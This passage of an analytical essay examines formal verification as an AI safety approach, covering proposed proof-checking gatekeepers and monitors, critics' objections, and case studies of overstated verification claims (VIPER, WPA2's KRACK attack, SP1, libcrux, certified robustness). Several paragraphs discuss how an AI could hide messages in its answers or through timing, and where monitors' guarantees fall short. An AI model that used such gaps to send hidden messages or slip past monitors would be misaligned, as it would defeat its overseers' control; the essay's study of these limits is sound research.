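However, a developer that also writes the world model would keep a good deal of influence. Mobileye's assumption about how hard the car in front can brake is a very small world model. In the earlier example, where the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, lowering the front car's assumed maximum braking from 8 to 6 m/s² cuts the required gap from about 111 metres to 93 without changing the rule against hitting the car in front.

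Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, claiming that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" means that the laws of physics rule out the harm, not that somebody has persuaded a judge. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a powerful AI system will search for every weakness, and that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has one it will find. They would therefore put "gatekeepers" between AI systems and the world. An AI could run any calculation, but it would have to submit a proof with each proposed action, and a simple checker would block any action whose proof failed.

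This is a good reason to want a proof. It does not show that a suitable proof exists for the harms people fear most.

### The case against guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson published a long critique of these proposals in 2024. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, quotes it extensively in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson's main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that bugs would not make the program fail, but it did not cover a defective transistor in the computer, let alone the landing itself.

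A proof about a physical outcome would need an accurate model and, according to Dickson, detailed data about the starting conditions. AI may help with the proof, but modelling and specification are harder and come first. If they require superintelligence, that help will come too late. Buyers would also have no easy way to confirm that a machine was the one described in the proof. Dickson therefore expects no provably safe DNA synthesisers, no strong guarantees that drones will never hurt anyone and no chatbots that provably never misinform.

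Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, turned down an offer to co-author the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) made three objections. First, even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than proof tools can usefully handle. Ignoring the rounding in those numbers would simplify the mathematics, but the conclusions would no longer apply to the real model.

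Second, the three-part proposal only moves the problem, because the developer must still convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He estimates that a synthesiser that could prove its DNA was safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The third objection concerns plans to build verified tools instead of general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such tools could compete with machine learning on the tasks it does best. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent, since anyone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and automatically carry out each answer.

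### The defenders' answers

Ammann largely agrees that large neural networks are too complex to verify. Guaranteed Safe AI would instead verify what the AI proposes to do. Tegmark has suggested having AI systems write out the algorithms they discover as ordinary code, which people could then verify.

Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, by listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The proof then wouldn't need perfect data about the starting conditions or a theory of human psychology. A monitor could watch for events outside the model and hand control to a more cautious backup system.

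A cautious model can become too vague to be useful. A discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post about Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro's plans for the field, includes an example. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. A simple method for bounding x − x treats the two x's as unrelated and reports a range from −1 to 1, though the answer is always 0. Better methods remove this particular error, but in a complicated system such errors can accumulate until the bound allows almost anything.

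Defenders have proposed narrow specifications for DNA synthesis. Ammann argues that to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface, without simulating a whole human body. Ammann accepts that this test would also block some helpful gene therapies. It would still allow a virus that destroyed wheat, because it only covers human cells. Omohundro's version is narrower, with a biosafety board approving a list of safe sequences and the machine provably refusing everything else. That sounds achievable, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, which Hatfield-Dodds thought was beyond current science.

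Ammann also limits the proposal to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about powerful AI in general when they discuss importance. He called the programme "vaporware" and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

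The remark about monitoring is unfair, since the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor checks whether the model still holds. The complaint about scope is harder to answer, because one of the dangers Ammann wants to contain is an AI system that manipulates the people it talks to, and ordinary conversation is outside the proposal's scope. The defenders would have to keep such a system away from open-ended conversation, and so give up much of what people use AI for.

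### Attacks that nobody listed

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, an essay by a researcher who works on verified systems, defends verification against the worry that nobody can list every attack, arguing that no such list is needed. Suppose a specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express, and a proof shows that the program always meets the specification. An attacker who could inject arbitrary code could make the program perform the forbidden behaviour, which would contradict the proof. The proof therefore rules out such injections even if the specification never mentions them.

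The essay gives the example of an Internet service that adds positive numbers. The essay argues that even a specification requiring only positive outputs would be enough, because an attacker who controlled the service could make it return zero, which would violate the specification.

This works only if the injected code can control the output. Imagine that the service runs any code a visitor sends, returns the result if it is positive, and otherwise returns 1. It meets the weak specification because it returns only positive numbers. Yet a visitor could have it read a stored password and return it encoded as a positive number. Requiring the correct sum would stop the password from leaking through the output, but the service could still run the visitor's code before returning that sum, unless the specification also covered everything else the program does.

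Within its model, a proof that a system meets a full functional specification excludes every attack that would change a behaviour the specification fixes, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The essay acknowledges that secrets can leak through timing, which such specifications usually leave out. The proof also does not stop someone who steals a valid password or persuades an authorised user to approve a payment.

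Attacks on hardware can break a proof's assumptions. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it, but in a Rowhammer attack, a program flips bits in some rows of a memory chip by reading neighbouring rows in a certain pattern. Omohundro would extend the model to cover the physics of the chip, which might make it possible to find and avoid every dangerous pattern, but someone would first have to know that the physics mattered.

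A dishonest author can also exploit any freedom that the specification leaves. Jaeger and Hardin's malicious developer leaked a password through the order of accounts in a correct list. To stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers in a similar way, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that each answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then send at most one bit by answering or declining to answer, though it might also send information by varying how long it took. The defence is strong for problems with a single right answer, but few problems in engineering design or business planning have one.

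### From memory safety to safety in the world

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of several safety methods, and Ammann says it will not solve all of AI risk. Nearly everyone accepts that engineers can prove narrow properties such as memory safety, which means a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The two sides dispute whether proving enough of these properties would make a system safe in the physical world.

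Inside a computer, joint proofs can reduce the number of specifications an auditor has to trust. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, by the same researcher as the essay on subversion, describes proofs that cover an application, its compiler and its processor together. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The application's author might assume that this returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's author assumes that it never happens and lets the compiler delete later safety checks. Each could prove their own part correct, but a joint proof would fail if the disagreement affected the final result. An auditor therefore needs to trust only the top specification, which describes what the user wants, and the bottom one, which describes the hardware.

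The researcher's team used this approach for an Internet-connected lightbulb, and verified the software of a garage-door opener that obeys only commands from the holder of a secret key. That property is useful, but the garage's owner also wants to keep out burglars who pry the door open.

Omohundro wants to extend such joint proofs to self-driving cars, with formal models of every level from the chips to society. One harm he lists is that somebody could hire or take control of many cars and use them to block roads for extortion. This would be hard to rule out, because every car might obey its own rules and hit nothing. The specification would have to cover the whole fleet and distinguish extortion from an ordinary traffic jam. Hatfield-Dodds sees this as the general problem, because safety is a property of a whole system, including the people around it. He challenges the other side to specify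 a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research on preventing pandemics.

A partial specification can still be useful. Panchekha, a programming-languages researcher, points out that engineers can often formalise a system's lower-level requirements even when they cannot formalise its highest goals, and gives a hospital's neutron-therapy machine as an example. One could prove that the machine stops its beam on command without defining the right treatment for every patient.

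Some recent evidence comes from AI agents, which take actions such as booking flights or issuing refunds. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring agents while they run was the only approach already in commercial use, and that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 showed a similar pattern. This evidence supports the sceptics, though it concerns today's monitors and not a full world model.

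The largest practical test of the defenders' view is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI was improving so quickly that the programme no longer needed to fund specialised models. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the Internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

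*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current director's plan for the programme, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will start with cybersecurity and move on to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Neither document attributes the change to a failure to model the physical world. But the programme has moved towards the kinds of software that Galois already considered specifiable, so success there would not refute the sceptics.

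Ammann also writes that as AI takes over the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. Easier proofs therefore make it more important who writes the specification, wherever one is possible. The programme has not yet worked out how to let the people affected decide which risks are acceptable.

Some supporters have softened their language. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), a newsletter previously called *Progress in GSAI*, dropped "Guaranteed Safe AI" from its name partly because "guarantee" does not suggest several imperfect layers of defence. Safety engineers call this approach Swiss cheese because each layer has holes, which hopefully do not line up.

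### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects included a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it a "beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper that the project would fail. To win, the co-author needs a formally verified design and at least three physical copies by the end of 2026. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, all of them secure. Experts who have seen the design must then try and fail to pick the lock by the end of 2027.

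The high-security locks described earlier passed their standards because the standards never mentioned bumping. A proof could fail in the same way. Participants in the discussion asked whether "picking" would include using an electronic device shaped like a key that could find the right pattern by touch, and one argued that defining the word was a large part of the challenge. The two sides agreed to let the team behind the online forum LessWrong settle any disputes, so an outside body would decide whether the definition was adequate.

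The co-author later put the chance of success below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started. If nobody builds the lock, Hatfield-Dodds will win the bet, but that will be little evidence about whether the lock was possible. A lock that survived would be much more informative, since it would show that a proof about a physical object can withstand hostile experts, although a lock is far simpler than a power grid.

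To persuade the sceptics about larger systems, the defenders would need to run something like a power grid under a published world model for several years. The model would have to be loose enough to cover what happened and tight enough to let the grid do its job, and outsiders would have to choose the acceptable risk and try to break the system. The defenders should lose confidence if well-funded teams that can produce proofs easily keep writing models that are either too vague to use or wrong about the event that causes the failure, since that would suggest that the remaining problem is difficult for reasons other than cost.

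## Do verified products prove what their sellers say?

Processors and encryption software are much easier to specify than power grids, and developers have been selling them as formally verified since the 1980s. In several cases, outsiders later compared the advertised claim with the theorem behind it.

### VIPER, a processor sold as proved correct

In the 1980s, the British Ministry of Defence worried that computer faults would kill people. Its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) designed a processor called VIPER for jobs such as controlling aircraft and nuclear power stations. RSRE kept the design simple, and the chip stopped when it detected an error. The ministry licensed a small company, Charter Technologies, to exploit it commercially. Promotional material described VIPER as the first microprocessor on sale to have both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms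 to it".

RSRE described the processor at four levels of detail:

- The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers, the processor's small internal stores.
- The major-state level breaks each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic.
- The block level describes the main units of the processor and how data pass between them.
- The gate level is the circuit that a manufacturer builds.

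The advertised claim needed an unbroken chain of proof from the first level to the last. RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to produce machine-checked proofs for the upper part of the chain. Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* how little of the chain existed.

Cohn had proved that the major-state level matches the top level. But both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not depend on what that unit did, so it would have succeeded even if the unit could not add. Cohn therefore wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER verified on that basis alone. Cohn had also worked out what the block-level design does for each instruction, but had not finished proving that these results match the top level.

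In an independent review commissioned by NASA, the US space agency, Brock and Hunt (1991, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*) found that nobody had formally proved the lower part of the chain either, and concluded that the formal verification "was never completed". RSRE had compared each block with its circuit in a simulator, using more than 6,000 test patterns that were supposed to cover every possible input, but it had never proved that they did. The 32-bit arithmetic unit was too big to test this way, so RSRE tested 4-bit slices of it and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole.

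The reviewers had a competing interest because one of them, Hunt, had designed and verified a rival processor, and their report compares VIPER unfavourably with it throughout. But they reached the same conclusion as Cohn, whose own proofs were at issue.

Even a finished proof would not have covered some of the features that made VIPER attractive. The top-level specification left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond in time. It also did not define what the arithmetic meant. When a 32-bit processor adds 1 to 2,147,483,647, the resulting bits mean 2,147,483,648 if the program treats its numbers as never negative, and −2,147,483,648 if it allows negative numbers. According to the informal description, the chip would stop on such an overflow. The formal specification defined how to calculate an overflow signal but never mentioned negative numbers,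 so a programmer could not use it to prove that the signal appears exactly when the answer is wrong.

Cohn's work exposed mistakes in the specifications. At the major-state level, for example, the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one the processor had just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents and had started building before Cohn began. A proof about those specifications would therefore have established little about the chips.

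### The ministry's reply and the lawsuit

In the foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, accepted that the proof was incomplete but said that informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips had made his team confident in the design. In August 1989, RSRE had rechecked the circuit of the latest version with a better technique, which confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs for the tool. Kershaw also conceded that, as Fetzer had argued, nobody can strictly prove a physical device correct.

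The ministry conceded less. In May 1991 the minister Kenneth Carlisle told Parliament that the matter was a "debate among theoreticians" about what counts as proof, that nobody had found an error in the design, and that VIPER remained the best processor available for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). The debate was real, and *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) reported that the controversy revealed fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". A generous definition might let RSRE's simulations count as proof, but it would not supply the step between the top level and the block level, which, as far as Brock and Hunt could find, nobody had completed by any method.

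*VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) passed on to other researchers a *Computer Weekly* article reporting that an Australian company building railway signals around VIPER was threatening to sue. According to the article, RSRE had received Cohn's critical report in May 1988, but Charter said it had not seen the report until mid-1989. Marconi, which made the chips, had still not seen it in July 1990. The ministry called the dispute "a matter of interpretation", although John Cullyer, formerly RSRE's chief scientist on the project, had indicated that he agreed with the NASA review's conclusions.

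Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation in January 1991, alleging that nobody had proved the design and that Charter had wasted its money as a result. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 to cover the ministry's legal costs if Charter lost. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the case, according to an article from *The Independent* in RISKS Digest (1991). No court decided whether "proved" had been a false description. Charter's managing director blamed the closure on losses from VIPER and the ministry's refusal to extend other contracts.

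In 1988, a minister expected VIPER to go into critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Three years later, Carlisle told Parliament that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control used it.

The claim seems to have begun as overconfidence. RSRE's scientists published their specifications and hired an outsider to check them, which people planning a deception would be unlikely to do. Cullyer had also worked out a proof by hand before Cohn's work showed that it could not be right. But the evidence looks worse for RSRE after May 1988, when it had a report warning that the sales claims were misleading. Cohn found one of those claims on a registration form for a symposium that RSRE was hosting in September 1988. The form may have been printed before the report arrived, so it does not prove that anyone repeated a claim they knew to be wrong. The companies that were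 making and selling VIPER said that RSRE kept the report from them. If their accounts are accurate, that is stronger evidence of self-interest.

### The Wi-Fi proof and the repeated message

Unlike the VIPER proof, the best-known proof about Wi-Fi was finished, and it still seems to be correct. WPA2 was for years the standard security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This "four-way handshake" confirms that both know the network's password and gives them a fresh encryption key. In 2005, He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell proved, under various assumptions, that the key stays secret even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption WPA2 uses afterwards is very secure, as long as it never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. Cryptography Engineering's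 *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes both results and calls the 2005 paper "good, important work".

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef of the Belgian university KU Leuven published a way to make phones and laptops repeat packet numbers:

1. The access point sends the third handshake message. The phone replies with the fourth, installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning.
2. The attacker, who has placed a device between the two, blocks the phone's reply.
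3. The access point assumes that its message got lost and sends it again.
4. The phone accepts the message, installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.

The phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits that depends only on the key and the packet number. It combines them using XOR, which also featured in Telegram's secret chats. Suppose the keystream for packet 1 is 1011 and the packet contains 0011, which the attacker can guess because it is a standard handshake message. The phone transmits 1000, and the attacker combines this with 0011 to recover the keystream, 1011. When the numbering restarts, the phone encrypts a private packet, 0110, with the same keystream and transmits 1101. The attacker combines this with 1011 and reads 0110.

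Vanhoef points out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the attack does not violate the properties the 2005 paper proved, because the attacker never learns the key. In an extreme case, a phone running Android 6.0 installed an all-zero key the second time. This seems to have happened because a remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggests that devices clear the key from memory after installing it. The key from the handshake was still secret, as the theorem guaranteed, but the phone had stopped using it.

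The 2005 model did not let the access point resend the third message. Slides from one of Vanhoef's later talks, also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, state that the proofs "did not model retransmissions". The attacker in the model could replay old messages, but a phone rejects exact copies because each message carries a counter. The access point gives a genuine repeat a new counter value, so the phone accepts it. The theorem also concerned which key the two sides agree on, while the attack exploits what the phone does when it installs that key.

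According to the slides, researchers had proved the handshake secure and the encryption secure, but never the combination. The encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat, which the handshake proof did not establish. Each result was reasonable alone, but people who put them together could easily have thought WPA2 had been proved secure. In a talk to the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, Vanhoef (2017) described the handshake as "proven as secure" and then explained that this meant only that the key was secret.

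The proof was an academic analysis of a published standard, and He and colleagues had no apparent reason to choose an easy property. Researchers also drop details like retransmission to keep a model manageable. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* concludes that a protocol's specification may be too imprecise to guarantee security, and that real software may not match the version in the proof.

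A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the Wi-Fi standard's official countermeasure in *Release the Kraken*. Another team then spent about 12 person-months building a model in which an attacker could exploit repeated packet numbers. The model reproduced Vanhoef's attack on the unrepaired protocol, and the team proved that the keys stay secret once the repairs are added. Formal methods could therefore have handled the missing event if someone had thought to include it.

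### SP1 Hypercube and the 62 instructions

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which other people can check without running it again. SP1 imitates a processor with a public instruction set called RISC-V. For each instruction it executes, SP1 fills in a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. If the equations accepted incorrect rows, someone could pass off a false calculation as correct.

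In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1, covering 62 instructions. Gunton (2026) compared the announcement with the Lean files in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*. Gunton wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain and wants systems like SP1 to be safe enough for Ethereum to depend on.

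A typical theorem covers one instruction. It states that if a row satisfies SP1's equations, records a real instruction rather than padding, and contains numbers that match the processor's state beforehand, then SP1 and the official RISC-V model reach the same state. This property, called soundness, means that SP1 accepts no wrong steps. The project did not try to prove completeness, which would mean that SP1 accepts every right step. Gunton considers "soundness" a more accurate word than the announcement's "correctness".

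The proofs also use four axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. One switches off an optional link between the simulated processor and its host. Two state that a particular memory check always succeeds, which should be true of SP1, but Lean reached its computation limit before confirming it. The fourth matters more because it assumes that SP1's own memory-protection feature is off, so the theorems do not cover SP1 with the feature on. In that case, the equation that forces SP1 to check each instruction against the loaded program has no effect.

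Individual theorems have further conditions. Those for storing and loading data, for example, assume that the address fits in memory. The theorems also do not show that a whole program runs correctly, because the project did not cover the mechanism that links one instruction to the next. The announcement listed this limitation and several others.

### A condition that hid a faulty jump

One of the 62 instructions, JALR, makes a program jump to a new address. RISC-V requires the processor to add two numbers and then set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. If the numbers are 1,000 and 5, the sum is 1,005 and the program should jump to 1,004. SP1 left out the final step, so it would try to jump to 1,005 and crash because that address is not a multiple of four.

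The theorem for JALR assumes that the sum is a multiple of four before any adjustment. That excludes 1,005, so the theorem does not cover the case that fails. A comment in the file says that the condition "can be proved from constraints on newest sp1 branch", so the comment's author saw the missing proof as a gap to fill later.

But removing the condition would probably not have exposed the fault, because SP1's equations reject 1,005 and a soundness theorem covers only the rows they accept. Even if SP1 rejected every jump, it would still be sound, because it would accept no incorrect ones. Only a completeness theorem or a test would have caught the mistake.

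The group that maintains the standard RISC-V tests had included one for JALR, and it caught the error. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests that applied to it, failing that one and another for an instruction it had never supported. Compilers seldom produce jumps like the one in the example, so the practical effect may have been small, but somebody could have used one to stop SP1 from producing a proof.

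After the JALR discovery, Alex Hicks audited the remaining theorems with the help of an AI agent. He found that the theorem for SLTI, an instruction that compares two numbers, was vacuous. Somebody had copied a condition from a neighbouring section, and as a result the theorem required the same number to be both 0 and 1. Four theorems about loading data compared SP1 with the wrong instruction, one that loads a single byte instead of two or four. All six load theorems, including those four, also relied on unfinished lemmas, which Lean accepts provisionally if the author writes the word "sorry". Three instructions had no theorem at all. Gunton's final count was 51 complete and correct proofs:

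| Instructions | Who did the proofs | Claimed | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | Nethermind | 41 | 40 |
| Jumps, branches and address-building | Succinct | 10 | 7 |
| Loading and storing data | Succinct | 11 | 4 |

All but one of the 11 shortfalls were therefore in the part that Succinct, the developer, proved itself. This does not show that Succinct cared less about accuracy, because instructions that use memory may be harder to verify and Nethermind specialises in this work. But Succinct also wrote the announcement that claimed all 62, and it could have learned that three theorems were missing without finding a subtle error.

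Several facts suggest that Succinct did not intend to deceive. It published the files on the day of the announcement, with the word "sorry" and the explanatory comments still in them. Gunton says that the announcement contained "significant misleading statements", but attributes these to genuine errors and an attempt to simplify for a general audience. Succinct acknowledged the JALR fault promptly and fixed it in its next release. SLTI had worked correctly all along, and its theorem was easy to prove once someone corrected the typing error.

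Gunton's recommendations would make such claims easier to check. Developers should:

- state a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts
- record exactly which versions of the product and the standard the proofs cover
- rebuild the proofs whenever the relevant code changes
- have a fresh reader and an AI system review the theorems, and test the claims, before announcing them

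The Lean files also did not record which version of SP1 the equations came from, so a customer could not confirm that the theorems applied to the version on sale. The second recommendation addresses this gap.

### libcrux and the proofs that nobody checked

In February 2026, a harsher dispute began over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen translated the definition of ML-KEM in the US standard FIPS 203 into F\*, a language for writing specifications and proofs. Its documentation described much of the running code as verified against that translation.

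On 5 February, Symbolic Software, a company that sells competing security services, published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries and a paper called *Verification Theatre*. Cryspen replied a week later with a post called "The strengths and limits of formal verification". According to the extracts in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, Cryspen said two of the faults were in a fallback routine and an unverified wrapper, and wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". It said it would be very interested to hear of any.

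Symbolic Software responded by pointing out three mistakes. The simplest is in Cryspen's specification of the step that expands a small number x, stored in d bits, into a number between 0 and 3,328. FIPS 203 multiplies x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program rounds by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and dropping the remainder. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the opposite step, where the divisor is 3,329. The author had evidently used it for both steps.

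When d is 1 and x is 0, the standard gives (0 + 1)/2, which rounds down to 0. The specification gives (0 + 1,664)/2, or 832. The difference is serious because ML-KEM uses this step to turn each bit of a secret message into a number. It then adds small random errors, which decryption must remove. Decryption decodes 832 as 0 but 833 as 1, so a program that followed the specification would decrypt the 0 as a 1 whenever the error was positive.

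The running code used the right formula, so the mistake harmed no users. It also did not make Cryspen's proof easier. A full check would have compared the correct code with the incorrect specification and failed.

(Symbolic Software exaggerates when it writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input. When d is 11 and x is 0, both give 0, and for that value of d they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.)

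The second mistake was also in the specification, which left out a conversion step during encryption and so added numbers in two incompatible formats. Here too the running code was right. The third mistake was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, are never larger than 1. Somebody had apparently copied it from the lemma for 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the limit.

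The proof checker didn't reject the false lemma because it was in a part of the library that Cryspen had listed as slow to verify, and by default the build process accepted proofs in such parts without checking them. The build process also skipped the proof that would have compared the encryption code with the faulty specification. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that turned the slow checks on. Yet Cryspen's status table had a "yes" for the correctness of both parts of the library.

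Cryspen's sentence about its verified code was still defensible in one sense, since none of the three mistakes affected the code that users run. But Symbolic Software has the better case about the table, because a customer who read "yes" there would have thought that a computer had checked the proofs.

It also complains that Cryspen's reply did not address four earlier faults, some of them in a related library. In one, a message counter silently returned to zero after reaching its limit and so reused numbers that encryption must use only once, much as the Wi-Fi phones did. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, and that Cryspen's chief executive later copied the fixes in under his own name. This is one side's account of a quarrel between competitors. The arithmetic and the build settings are stronger evidence because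 anyone can check them.

Symbolic Software calls the gap between Cryspen's claims and its proofs "a choice". The wrong constant and the false lemma were almost certainly errors, because neither gained Cryspen anything. Cryspen seems to have skipped slow proofs for commercial convenience, since this saves developers time every day. The table is harder to explain, but its author may have recorded what colleagues had once proved or what they hoped to prove. The heading of the file with the false lemma gave the file's status as "Lax", meaning not fully checked, and a company trying to deceive people would probably have changed that too.

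### What seL4's list of assumptions adds

The developers of seL4 publish their proof's assumptions and exclusions where prospective users can read them. A similar list for VIPER would have had to state that the specification did not cover resets or memory failures, and that the proof did not extend to the circuit. Cohn published most of this in 1988, but in academic papers, while customers saw the advertisements. A list of assumptions for WPA2 might have prompted somebody to ask who was making sure that packet numbers never repeat.

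Publishing assumptions does less to prevent the errors found in SP1 and libcrux. Succinct's list of several limitations and Cryspen's public table were written by hand, and both were wrong about which proofs were complete. The proof checker could list the incomplete proofs automatically, because it records which lemmas it has accepted without proof. Only people can judge whether an assumption is reasonable, or notice that the specification leaves out something important.

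### Telling error from self-interest

Honest errors should sometimes make a product look worse or a proof harder, as the libcrux constant did. The errors of detail in these cases went both ways, but every summary that customers read was too favourable: VIPER's "proof", Succinct's 62 instructions and Cryspen's "yes". That pattern fits self-interest, or at least a habit of checking good news less carefully than bad. But it is weak evidence, because critics rarely investigate companies that claim too little.

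Evidence of what each developer knew when it made its claim would be more informative. For VIPER, this would be RSRE's correspondence about Cohn's report and the dates on which it approved later advertisements. For SP1, drafts of the announcement might show whether anyone had counted the theorems. For libcrux, the records of past proof checks would help most. It would be deception if somebody at Cryspen ran the slow checks, saw them fail and left "yes" in the table. Never running them would be carelessness, though it would also have saved the company time and made its product easier to sell.

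## What machine-learning guarantees cover

Cryspen could compare its code with a published standard that defines every step of ML-KEM. No one has defined with the same precision what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, so developers of machine-learning systems prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to a photograph will not change the model's answer. The mathematics is usually sound, but the strength of the guarantee depends on a few choices that the developer normally makes, such as what counts as a small change.

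### Certified robustness

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. It is certifiably robust within a radius R of a particular picture if somebody has proved that no change smaller than R alters the label. Researchers often measure the size of a change by treating the picture as a list of colour values between 0 and 1. They square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the square root.

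This definition does not mention the correct label, so a classifier that labels every picture a cat satisfies it at every picture and for any radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Position* to argue that a certificate alone gives a user little useful information.

Researchers can exclude this trick by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same within the radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, the cat classifier would score about 0.1 percent. But researchers need the correct labels to calculate certified accuracy, and nobody has them when the classifier is in use. Cullen and colleagues point out that a picture an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. The radius then measures how far somebody would have to change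 the picture to remove the wrong answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a simple formula for the radius. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each one, and returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often. If σ is the noise level and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and p is more than half, the radius is

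R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. 90 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when the classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "cat" and 1.16 when it labels 99 percent of them "cat".

To see why this works, imagine the noisy copies as a round cloud with the original picture at its centre. An attacker who alters the picture moves the whole cloud. The worst arrangement for the defender is a flat boundary straight ahead of the attacker, with everything beyond it labelled "dog". If 90 percent of the cloud is on the "cat" side, that boundary must be 1.28σ from the centre. The attacker therefore has to move the centre at least that far before half of the cloud crosses over and "cat" loses its majority.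 (Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty.)

The developer can get a larger radius by adding more noise, but the classifier then makes more mistakes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that classified 67 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. At a radius of 3, they reached 12 percent, with a classifier that was right on 44 percent of unaltered pictures.

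### Changes outside the radius

A guarantee with a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 of the usual 255 steps to a single colour value, or of 16 steps to each of 100 values. It does not cover brightening every colour value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by one step, which hardly anyone would notice. The picture has 150,528 colour values, so the total change is 1.52, more than twice the radius.

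Moving the camera slightly changes the picture even more. If a vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of the picture, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel turns 672 values from black to white or the reverse, a change of about 26. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. The certificates also do not cover a second photograph of the same object, a large sticker on it, or a backdoor planted in the model during training. The classifier may handle all of these well, but the theorem does not prove that it will.

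According to Cullen and colleagues, this threat model appeals to researchers because it applies to many kinds of system, makes attacks easy to construct, and roughly matches what people can perceive. Researchers openly state these reasons of convenience. The danger is that a user will later hear the word "guaranteed" and decide that no other protection is necessary.

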